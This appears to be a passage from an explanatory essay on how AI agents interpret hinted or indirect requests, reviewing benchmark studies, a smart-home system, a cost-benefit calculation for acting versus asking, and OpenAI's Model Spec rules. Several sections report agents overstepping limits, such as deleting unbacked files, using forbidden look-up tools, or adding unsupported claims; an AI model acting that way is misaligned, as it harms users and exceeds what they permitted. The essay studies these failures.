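For the indirect style, the model wrote six candidates, each using a different method from a list of twelve. A program rejected any candidate that was missing a number from the original. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the candidate still asked for the same thing, whether it was indirect, and whether it sounded like something a person would type.

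The requests came from three benchmarks:

- EnronQA has questions about real email archives. Software retrieves five emails, and the model answers from them. The study used 400 questions.
- ToolTalk has conversations in which users ask for things over several turns. The study used the 50 hard ones, with 28 tools. The agent passes a conversation only if it makes every required call and no incorrect ones.
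- WorkBench has simulated office tasks, scored by the final state of the records. The study used its 90 email tasks.

In one WorkBench task, the user asks "can you forward" to Carlos the latest email about designing a logo for the blog. To complete it, the agent has to search the mailbox, pick the newest match, find Carlos's address and call the forwarding tool. The rewrites below are invented, but each follows one of the twelve methods:

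| Method | Possible rewrite | What the agent still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder whether the hearer could help | "I was wondering if you could forward Carlos the latest email about the blog logo." | Almost nothing. |
| State a wish | "I'd like Carlos to have the latest email about the blog logo." | That it should forward the email instead of writing a new one. |
| Mention something missing | "Carlos still doesn't have the latest email about the blog logo." | That this is a request, and what the user wants done. |

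The first is nearly a formula and the third is a hint. An agent might respond to the hint by finding the email and asking "Shall I forward it to him?" Most people would consider that a good answer. But WorkBench gives the agent only one message from the user, so nobody answers the question, the email isn't forwarded and the agent fails. An agent that copied the text into a new message to Carlos would also fail, even though Carlos would have the information.

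### What indirect wording cost

The main model was GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives its success rate with the original wording, then the change in percentage points for four of the styles.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |

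Indirect wording was the only style that reliably lowered all three scores. The 95% confidence interval for the loss was 10.9 to 35.4 points on ToolTalk and 4.1 to 17.8 on WorkBench. Direct rewrites made no reliable difference, so having a model rephrase the request doesn't by itself explain the losses. Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons of this kind without correcting for multiple comparisons. The ToolTalk result would remain significant after a correction, but the WorkBench result would be borderline on its own.

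The three losses are measured on different scales. A ToolTalk conversation has about four user turns, and the agent fails the whole conversation if it misses a single call. The share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 points, about half as much as the share of conversations it passed.

On EnronQA, the model got about 13 more of the 400 questions wrong. The rate at which the software found the right email fell by only 1.8 points, so the model must have had the right email for some of the new wrong answers.

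Two other models also did worse on ToolTalk when requests were indirect. GPT-5.4 mini dropped 19.7 points from 37.3%, and Kimi K2.6 dropped 14.3 points from 39.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest starting score and lost the most points, but GPT-5.4 mini lost a larger share of its starting score. Chen and colleagues tested only GPT-5.6 Terra on WorkBench.

ToolTalk's starting scores are surprisingly low. In the original *ToolTalk* (2023), GPT-4 passed 50.0% of the hard conversations, so scores have risen by less than three points in three years. On WorkBench's email tasks, by contrast, GPT-4 scored 48% in 2024 and GPT-5.6 Terra scores over 90%. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected faults in that benchmark's scoring and answers, and ToolTalk may have faults too. Such faults wouldn't explain the loss from indirect wording, since the same answer key applies to every style, but they would make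 the size of the loss harder to interpret.

### Actions left out

An agent that misunderstands a hint could do the wrong thing or do too little. On ToolTalk, GPT-5.6 Terra mainly did too little, making fewer of the required calls. It also made incorrect calls more often, but that increase of 3.0 points could easily be due to chance.

On WorkBench the agent nearly always did something. It made no tool call at all in only 1.5% of tasks with indirect wording, compared with 0.4% originally. Chen and colleagues conclude that it acted but left the records in the wrong state. Their figures allow a more precise description. Styles and colleagues count any change to the records that doesn't match the correct result as a side effect. If Chen and colleagues did the same, the failures divide up like this:

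| Share of all WorkBench tasks | Original | Indirect | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 9.3% | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| Failed with an unwanted change | 8.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Failed without making any tool call | 0.4% | 1.5% | 12.2% |
| Failed after making calls that changed nothing | 0.0% | 12.2% | 4.5% |

The last row is the result of subtracting the two rows above it from the first. With the original wording, nearly every failure involved a wrong change to the records. With indirect wording, the agent apparently looked something up and then changed nothing in about one task in eight, so the "wrong state" was often the records' original state. With formal wording, the agent more often didn't start the task.

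An agent that searches the mailbox and stops may have taken the remark as a question and reported what it found. Or it may have recognised the request and asked for permission, which is sometimes appropriate. The published figures don't separate these cases, so "omission" here means only that the required action didn't happen.

Chen and colleagues also report that the agent's tool calls matched the expected ones less closely when the wording was indirect, by 8.4 points. This result adds little evidence about whether the agent carries out indirect requests, because casual wording lowered the same measure by 14.8 points and left the agent's success rate almost unchanged.

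### Whether hints caused the loss

The experiment doesn't establish that agents handle conventional formulas well and hints badly, partly because its indirect requests include both. The instructions to the judging model counted "I was wondering what..." and "Do you happen to know..." as indirect, along with true hints.

A grammatical analysis found that the main verb of the original request was missing from 16% to 40% of the indirect rewrites, depending on the benchmark. Most rewrites therefore kept the verb, as "I was wondering if you could forward..." does. Hints that leave the action unnamed were probably a minority, though these figures don't count them exactly, because a rewrite can replace the verb with a synonym. The agent lost 10.7 points overall on the WorkBench rewrites. It would have lost that much on both hints and near-formulas if they lowered scores equally, or about 27 points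 on hints and nothing on the rest if hints made up 40% of the rewrites and caused all of the loss.

Conventional indirect requests probably did little to reduce performance. WorkBench words each task in three ways, and many of its published examples use "can you", so the original score of 90.7% already reflects such requests. Rewriting every task as a direct request did not improve the score. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Terra handles "Can you forward this?" about as well as "Forward this", although the result is too uncertain to rule out a difference of a few points.

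The formal style is harder to explain. Its instructions included suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm..." and "Would you be able to let me know...", which are conventional indirect requests. Yet formal wording lowered performance about as much as indirect wording on WorkBench, and more than half as much on ToolTalk.

Chen and colleagues suggest that both styles hide the request by moving its verb out of the main clause. On WorkBench, the original verb remained the main verb in only 4.7% of indirect rewrites and 15.5% of formal ones. But verbose rewrites, which surrounded the request with chatter, kept the main verb in just 14.4% of cases and lowered scores by only 1.9 points, so the verb's position can't be the whole explanation.

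Another possibility is that some rewrites changed the request. The published instructions call every input a question about an email, but many WorkBench tasks are orders to do something. A model told to begin with "Could you please confirm" might turn an order to forward an email into "Could you please confirm that Carlos has the latest email about the blog logo?" An agent that checks and reports back has answered that question correctly. The judging model should have rejected such a rewrite, but it was told to check whether both versions were requests for the same information, which is a poor test for an order. It accepted all the formal WorkBench rewrites.

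The checks rejected more of the indirect rewrites. Only 64 of the 90 WorkBench rewrites passed them all, and most of the others failed because they no longer asked for the same thing as the original. A WorkBench task usually concerns one particular record, and a rewrite that hides the action often no longer identifies the record either. For example, "Carlos seems to be missing something about the logo" could refer to any of several emails.

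The published results still cover all 90 tasks, and it isn't clear what wording the agent received for the other 26. If it received the original wording, the loss on the 64 accepted rewrites was about 15 points, larger than reported. If it received the rejected rewrites, details missing from them could account for the whole loss of about ten tasks. The ToolTalk result is less susceptible to this problem because 83% of its indirect rewrites passed the check on meaning.

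Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewrites by hand and agreed every time on whether each one kept the original meaning. Only 20 of these were indirect. If one in thirty indirect rewrites had a fault, a sample of 20 would miss it about half the time, though it would probably reveal a much more common fault.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can complete less work when a user asks less plainly, but weak evidence about hints in particular. It also did not compare agents with people. A human assistant who read "I'm not sure Carlos ever got that email" might also check the mailbox and wait for an answer.

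### Formulas and hints in a smart home

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, come closer to separating formulas from hints. They tested systems that control household devices, using commands for 100 simulated homes. GPT-5 rewrote most of the commands in one of three styles. Its instructions included these examples:

| Style | Original command | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Set the kitchen light's brightness to 20. | "Can you set the kitchen light to 20?" |
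| Device implied | Set the kitchen light's brightness to 20. | "Make the kitchen pretty dim, around 20." |
| Goal only | Turn off the kitchen light. | "It is too bright in the kitchen." |

Explicit rewrites name the device and sound like speech, often with "can you" or "please". Goal-only rewrites are hints. One resembles "The air feels stuffy", which *Read the Room, Read the Image* classifies as mild. A system gets a request right only if it produces exactly the expected device commands, or refuses when the home can't do what the user wants.

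| System | Original | Explicit | Device implied | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 99% | 89% | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 (4B), trained on such commands | 100% | 91% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 (4B), prompted only | 79% | 42% | 44% | 20% |
| VCU-LLM | 96% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| Domux | 68% | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| Sasha | 62% | 34% | 45% | 41% |
| AdaHome | 47% | 23% | 28% | 20% |

Five of the seven systems did worse on hints than on explicit requests, by 3 to 23 points. Domux and Sasha did about 6 points better on hints. Every system also did worse on the explicit rewrites than on the original commands, and for five of them this drop was larger than any drop from explicit rewrites to hints. The untrained Qwen fell 37 points on the explicit rewrites, and adding "can you" is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The original commands are stiff and uniform, so casual phrasing in general may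 be part of the cause. Since each style made up a fixed share of the dataset, the styles may also cover different commands, some harder than others.

The scoring is also strict about hints. "It is too bright in the kitchen" could reasonably lead a system to dim the light or close the blinds, but the answer key accepts only turning the light off. However, about two-fifths of the test requests ask for a single thing that the home can't do, and a system can correctly refuse these without understanding what the user wanted.

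Trail's design shows how a hint can lead to inaction. It uses a model to choose a room, then a device, then an operation, and assigns each choice a probability. If the product of the three is below 0.27, Trail does nothing. In an invented example, the probabilities for "Can you set the kitchen light to 20?" are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.95, which gives 0.91, so Trail acts. For "It is too bright in the kitchen" the room is just as clear, but the model divides its probability between the light and the blinds, and then between dimming and switching off. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.6 and 0.45, the product is 0.26 and Trail does not act. A lower threshold would make it act on more hints and get more of them wrong.

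All these systems use small models, with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the large models behind most office agents. The robot experiments by Williams, Zhang and their colleagues don't show how large models would act, because people were controlling the robots. No study seems to have compared conventional indirect requests and hints on the same tasks using large models with office tools. Such a study would word each task both ways and keep only the hints where people agree on what the agent should do.

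## When an agent should act on a hint

The smart-home system Trail does nothing when the probability of its best guess is below 0.27. A fixed threshold may be good enough for lamps, but an agent that can cancel meetings has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. It can also ask the user, which is often better than acting or doing nothing.

### A calculation

Suppose an agent has guessed which action a user wants. Let *q* be the chance that the guess is right, *B* the benefit of the right action, *C* the harm of a wrong one, and *k* the burden of asking, mainly the interruption. Asking imposes *k* whatever the answer is, and the agent then acts only if the user says yes.

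| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C* |
| Ask first | *qB* − *k* |
| Do nothing | 0 |

Comparing the choices two at a time gives three rules:

- Acting beats asking when (1 − *q*)*C* < *k*, which means that the expected harm of a mistake is less than the cost of the question.
- Asking beats doing nothing when *q* > *k*/*B*.
- Acting beats doing nothing when *q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

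The first rule doesn't depend on *B*, because a user who wanted the action gets it whether or not the agent asks first. The usefulness of the action therefore doesn't justify skipping the question.

All the numbers below are invented. Let *B* = 10 and *k* = 1. For a conventional indirect request such as "Can you open the file?", let *q* = 0.96. For a hint, suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the remark is a request and, if it is, a 0.6 chance that the agent has picked the right action. Then *q* = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

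| Harm of a wrong action (*C*) | Wording | Act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formula | 9.56 | 8.6 | Act |
| 1 | Hint | 3.62 | 3.2 | Act |
| 10 | Formula | 9.2 | 8.6 | Act |
| 10 | Hint | −1.6 | 3.2 | Ask |
| 200 | Formula | 1.6 | 8.6 | Ask |
| 200 | Hint | −111.8 | 3.2 | Ask |

The wording should affect the agent's choice only when a mistake would do moderate harm. If the harm would be small, the agent should act on both the conventional request and the hint, and if it would be great, the agent should confirm both first. Under the first rule, the agent should ask before acting once *C* exceeds *k*/(1 − *q*), which is 25 for the conventional request and about 1.7 for the hint.

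Doing nothing is never the best choice in this table because both values of *q* are above *k*/*B*, which is 0.1. It can be the best choice when most of what the agent hears is meant for somebody else, as in the finance manager's meeting room. If *q* is 0.05 and *C* is 1, asking is worth −0.5 and acting is worth −0.45, so the assistant should do neither.

If the agent guesses wrong, the manager can correct it by saying "No, read them out." She can do this as easily after a harmless wrong action as after a question, so the chance of a correction doesn't favor either choice unless the wrong action can't be undone.

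### What the calculation leaves out

An agent's fifth question in an hour is more annoying than its first, and people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming every request.

This habit can undo the benefit of asking. Let *e* be the share of wrong proposals that a user approves without noticing the mistake. Asking is then worth

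*qB* − (1 − *q*)*eC* − *k*

For the hint with *C* = 200, the value of asking falls below zero once *e* exceeds about 3%. If the user approves one wrong proposal in ten, asking is worth −8.4, so the agent should stay silent. For the formula, asking would still be worth 7.8. The agent therefore has to ask few unimportant questions so that the user answers the important ones carefully, which is another reason to act without asking when mistakes are harmless.

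*C* also depends on how soon the user notices the mistake. If the agent wrongly dims the lights, she sees it at once and can turn them up again, but if it wrongly cancels a job interview, she may find out only when the candidate doesn't arrive. The agent can reduce *C* by telling her immediately what it has done.

The most serious difficulty is that the agent doesn't know *q*. If it acts when it should have asked, it loses (1 − *q*)*C* − *k*, using the true value of *q*. If it is almost certain of its guess but such guesses are right only 90% of the time, it loses nothing by acting when *C* is 10, because the expected harm equals *k*, the loss from asking. When *C* is 200, it loses 19, nearly twice the benefit of a correct action. The loss from overconfidence is therefore greatest where mistakes do the most harm. Overconfidence is a realistic worry, since GPT-4o was surer than people were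 that the Italian remarks had a hidden meaning.

### Whether a hint gives permission

The calculation also treats permission as just a good guess about what someone wants, but an agent can guess correctly and still lack permission. A man may be correctly certain that his neighbour would like her hedge trimmed, but he should still ask before going into her garden with shears.

There are three main positions on what an agent should do with a hint.

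**Acting on clear hints.** Helping people means responding to what they want without making them spell it out. Hota and Jokinen count "I don't know how to start this assignment" as a veiled request for guidance, and a reply that only expressed sympathy would be a poor one. Their participants preferred replies written with the implied intention in mind. However, those replies were text, which a user can ignore if it misses the point. *C* is therefore close to zero, which in the calculation justifies acting on almost any plausible guess, so the result provides little support for moving a meeting because of a remark.

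**An agent should have an explicit request before it does anything consequential.** Pinker and colleagues argued that people hint partly so that they can deny having asked, and they can deny having given permission in the same way. If the manager says "This folder is full of old drafts", the agent deletes them, and one turns out to matter, she can truthfully say that she never told it to delete anything. The record of the conversation wouldn't show whether she had wanted the drafts gone and then changed her mind, or had only been complaining.

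Asking her removes this doubt, because if she says yes, the decision is plainly hers. Some users will dislike being asked. Someone who hints that she would rather miss a meeting may not want to spell out that she is asking for an excuse. But if she would deny having ordered an action, nobody has taken responsibility for it, which is a good reason for the agent not to carry it out.

The main argument against this position is that it can't be applied mechanically, since even "Can you delete these drafts?" may be only a question about permissions. Somebody also has to decide which actions are consequential, which again requires estimating *C*. A strict version of the rule, under which the agent may not even mention the drafts, would make the agent less useful than a tactful colleague.

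**An agent can prepare the action and leave the last step to the user.** It finds the old drafts, lists them and waits for her to press a button. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a set of release notes, describes a similar design for shopping. With ChatGPT Wallet, an agent can look for a sweater or a hotel, but before it pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with her face or fingerprint.

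When an agent asks before acting on a hint, it usually helps to prepare the action first. A user can check a finished draft faster than she can answer an open question, and the draft shows her details that "Shall I write to him?" would not. But checking it still interrupts her, and she may approve it carelessly, as she might any other confirmation request. Asking for approval this way would make no sense for an action as simple as turning on a lamp.

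In Lepore and Stone's example, a yoga-studio clerk asks "Would you like one?" before booking a place that the customer hasn't quite requested. She in effect combines the last two positions, because she responds to the hint but leaves the decision to the customer.

### One remark, three tools

"It's getting late" shows how much depends on the tool. Take again the user who says it at 9:40 p.m., with a call to a colleague at ten and an early start the next day. Her agent can dim the lights, cancel the call and send the colleague an apology. She might want any combination of these, or none. The numbers are again invented, with *k* = 1:

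| Action | *q* | *B* | *C* | Act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Act |
| Cancel the call | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | −10 | 4 | Ask |
| Send an apology | 0.4 | 10 | 100 | −56 | 3 | Ask |

The agent is less sure that she wants the lights dimmed than that she wants the call cancelled, but dimming the lights is the only one of the three actions it should take unprompted, because she can turn them up again if it is wrong. Requiring an explicit request would be unreasonable here, and preparing a plan would take more effort than such a small task justifies.

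Cancelling the call also affects the colleague, who may have stayed up for it. If the agent is wrong, restoring the calendar entry won't necessarily bring him back. Even if agents should act on clear hints, this hint and the early start make it clear only that she is concerned about the time. She may want to shorten the call, have it now, or go ahead with it and complain.

Sending the apology is the worst action to take on a guess, because the agent would be writing to a third person in her name and couldn't undo it once he had read the message. The apology is also the easiest to prepare, since the agent can draft two sentences, show them to her and ask, "Shall I cancel your ten o'clock call and send him this?" That question covers both actions, and she can approve the cancellation while rewriting the apology.

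If she is only making small talk, the agent will have dimmed the lights and asked one unnecessary question. If she has left the room and can't answer, the agent can only act or do nothing. By the third rule, it would then need *q* above 0.75 to cancel the call and above 0.91 to send the apology, so it should do neither.

The three positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. The agent should act on the hint about the lights. For the call and the apology, it should prepare the action, because that responds to the hint and gets an explicit decision from the user. Requiring an explicit request matters most when the user doesn't reply, because it keeps the agent from treating her silence as consent.

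### Looking before asking

An agent can often improve its guess without interrupting anyone. Suppose that looking at a calendar takes almost no effort and would either raise the hint's *q* from 0.42 to 0.96 (with probability 0.4) or lower it to 0.06 (with probability 0.6). When *C* is 10, the agent would act in the first case, for a value of 9.2, and do nothing in the second. Checking the calendar is therefore worth 0.4 × 9.2 ≈ 3.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for asking straight away.

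Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, built an agent that uses this approach to decide how much to look up. Their standard example is the question "Where is Lin Wei?" The person asking may also want to know whether she is free to talk, but a typical agent reports only that she is in the café.

Before the agent uses any tools, AURA has a language model restate the literal question, list what else the user may want to know, and give a gap score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the literal answer is enough, and 1 means the real need is something else entirely. The score sets the maximum number of look-ups, from none for scores below 0.2 to five for scores of 0.8 or more, unless an overall limit is lower. For Lin Wei, the score of 0.6 allows three look-ups, but the agent stops after two because it has found that she is busy.

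Li and colleagues tested AURA in a simulated town with five characters. The agent could see where each character was and what they were doing, but had to use a tool to find out their mood, their plans or whether they were available. GPT-4o mini answered 100 questions, and the same model graded how well each answer covered the user's unstated need:

| Method | Coverage of the unstated need |
|---|---|
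| Answer from what is visible | 0.223 |
| Ordinary agent, up to three look-ups | 0.733 |
| AURA | 0.804 |
| AURA's limit on look-ups, without its suggestions of which tools to use | 0.827 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the agent look things up. AURA's extra gain over the ordinary agent is small but statistically reliable. It was largest, at 0.29, for questions whose wording gives no clue to the unstated need, like the one about Lin Wei. On questions about a person's hidden goal, AURA did slightly worse than the ordinary agent. The last row casts doubt on AURA's design, because the agent did better when it ignored the model's suggestions and tried the tools in a fixed order.

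The gap score estimates how far the user's need differs from her words. It shouldn't be used as a measure of *q*, because an agent can be sure that she wants something more without knowing what. AURA's advantage over the ordinary agent was smaller on questions with higher scores (*r* = −0.33), and Li and colleagues conclude that the score is a trigger for look-ups but doesn't predict how much they will help. Without worked examples of scoring in the prompt, the advantage in a smaller test of 25 questions fell from 0.163 to 0.035, which could be chance.

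Trying to cover unstated needs also had a drawback. People who compared AURA's answers with the ordinary agent's, and could see the true state of the town, rated AURA's as less factually accurate. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and more of their content had no basis in what the agent had looked up. For example, an agent that says "She's busy and probably wouldn't like to be disturbed" may have found out only that she is busy.

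Looking things up can also intrude on people's privacy. On 30 factual questions for which some tools were off limits, an ordinary agent used a forbidden tool 25.6% of the time. A version of AURA never did, because it did no look-ups for questions with a low gap score. If a user says "It's getting late", an agent has good reason to check her calendar to find out why, but hardly any reason to read her private messages.

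In these experiments, Li and colleagues tested answers to questions, not whether AURA would make an agent better at deciding when to cancel a meeting. Looking things up was also easy in the town, because its characters' hidden states followed fixed rules and the tools reported them correctly.

### Limits the user doesn't mention

An agent can guess the right action, or be told it outright, and still do harm in carrying it out. This often happened in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, where the requests were explicit but even the best model passed fewer than half. Someone who says "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose files that belong to a current project or have no backup. Someone who asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier doesn't want the supplier to read the internal comments about prices.

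The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, respected every limit in 50.0% of scenarios where a mistake risked irreversible harm. In many of the partial failures, agents could have discovered the limit but acted without checking the relevant settings or records.

These figures don't show how often agents fail in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Their agents also couldn't ask the user questions, as is common for agents that work in the background. The results do show that an agent can recognise what a user wants done and still overstep the limits she takes for granted.

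This affects how an agent should ask. If it asks "Shall I delete the old documents?", a user who is thinking of last year's invoices would say yes, and the agent would then delete her unfinished book too. Asking removes only the risks that the question brings to her attention, whereas in the calculation her answer settles whether she wants the action, so asking removes all the risk. A list of the files, with those that have no backup at the top, would help her much more than a yes-or-no question.

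### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that a model should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. For example, if a user pastes in an error message and writes nothing else, the model should assume that she wants an explanation. It should also avoid asking trivial questions. When the intention is unclear, it should make a safe guess and state its assumptions.

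The same document sets stricter rules for agents. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding, which is close to giving *C* extra weight when an action can't be undone. The agent must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. In OpenAI's example, a user describes a difficult situation with a colleague. The model can suggest how to approach the colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

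Read literally, this rule would forbid an agent to act on any hint, since "It's getting late" neither states nor logically implies that someone should dim the lights. OpenAI avoided that result with a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and agent about which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. A product's design can set this scope. For example, someone who installs an agent to manage her lights in the evening has arguably agreed in advance to let it dim them, but not to let it apologise to her colleagues.

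Under the 2025 document, agents should also prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters, it should offer to archive the emails instead and show the user a list of the newsletters first. OpenAI wanted a confirmation even though this request is direct, which matches the calculation's result for a formula when *C* is high. Archiving also lowers *C*, which reduces the need for questions.

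OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions. The first of the new version's five central values is faithfulness to human intent. In one of its examples, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it.

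The revised text limits this apparent move towards acting on hints. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage about people who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Even if a model is 99% sure that the user would cancel the ten o'clock call if she thought about it, that high *q* doesn't give it permission to cancel the call, because she hasn't made the decision.

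In two of the new examples, the request is explicit, but the model should still check with the user because of other information it has. In one, a user tells the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note for the restaurant. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to ignore the allergy, and also to add the note without asking, since the user never told the model about the allergy. In the other, a user has asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and later tells it to order a lava cake. The model should check with her first, unless she says that she is overriding her earlier instruction.

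The rule on controlling side effects also moved from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where they can override it explicitly. According to Infobae, the new version gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. thezvi regrets the demotion but reports an opinion that it changes little in practice, given what users could already permit. It may change nothing for hints, because a hint is not an explicit override.

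Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model, Claude. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. With hints, rules cannot fully replace a model's judgement, because nobody can list in advance every remark that might be a request. But a rule such as "never message a colleague unasked" makes an agent's behaviour easier for users to predict, and testers can check whether the agent follows it.

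Neither kind of document guarantees how an agent will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A company that gives an agent access to calendars and email can enforce some of the same limits in ordinary software, for instance by making the program that sends messages wait for the user's approval. The apology would then stay in drafts until the user approved it, however confidently the model had interpreted "It's getting late".
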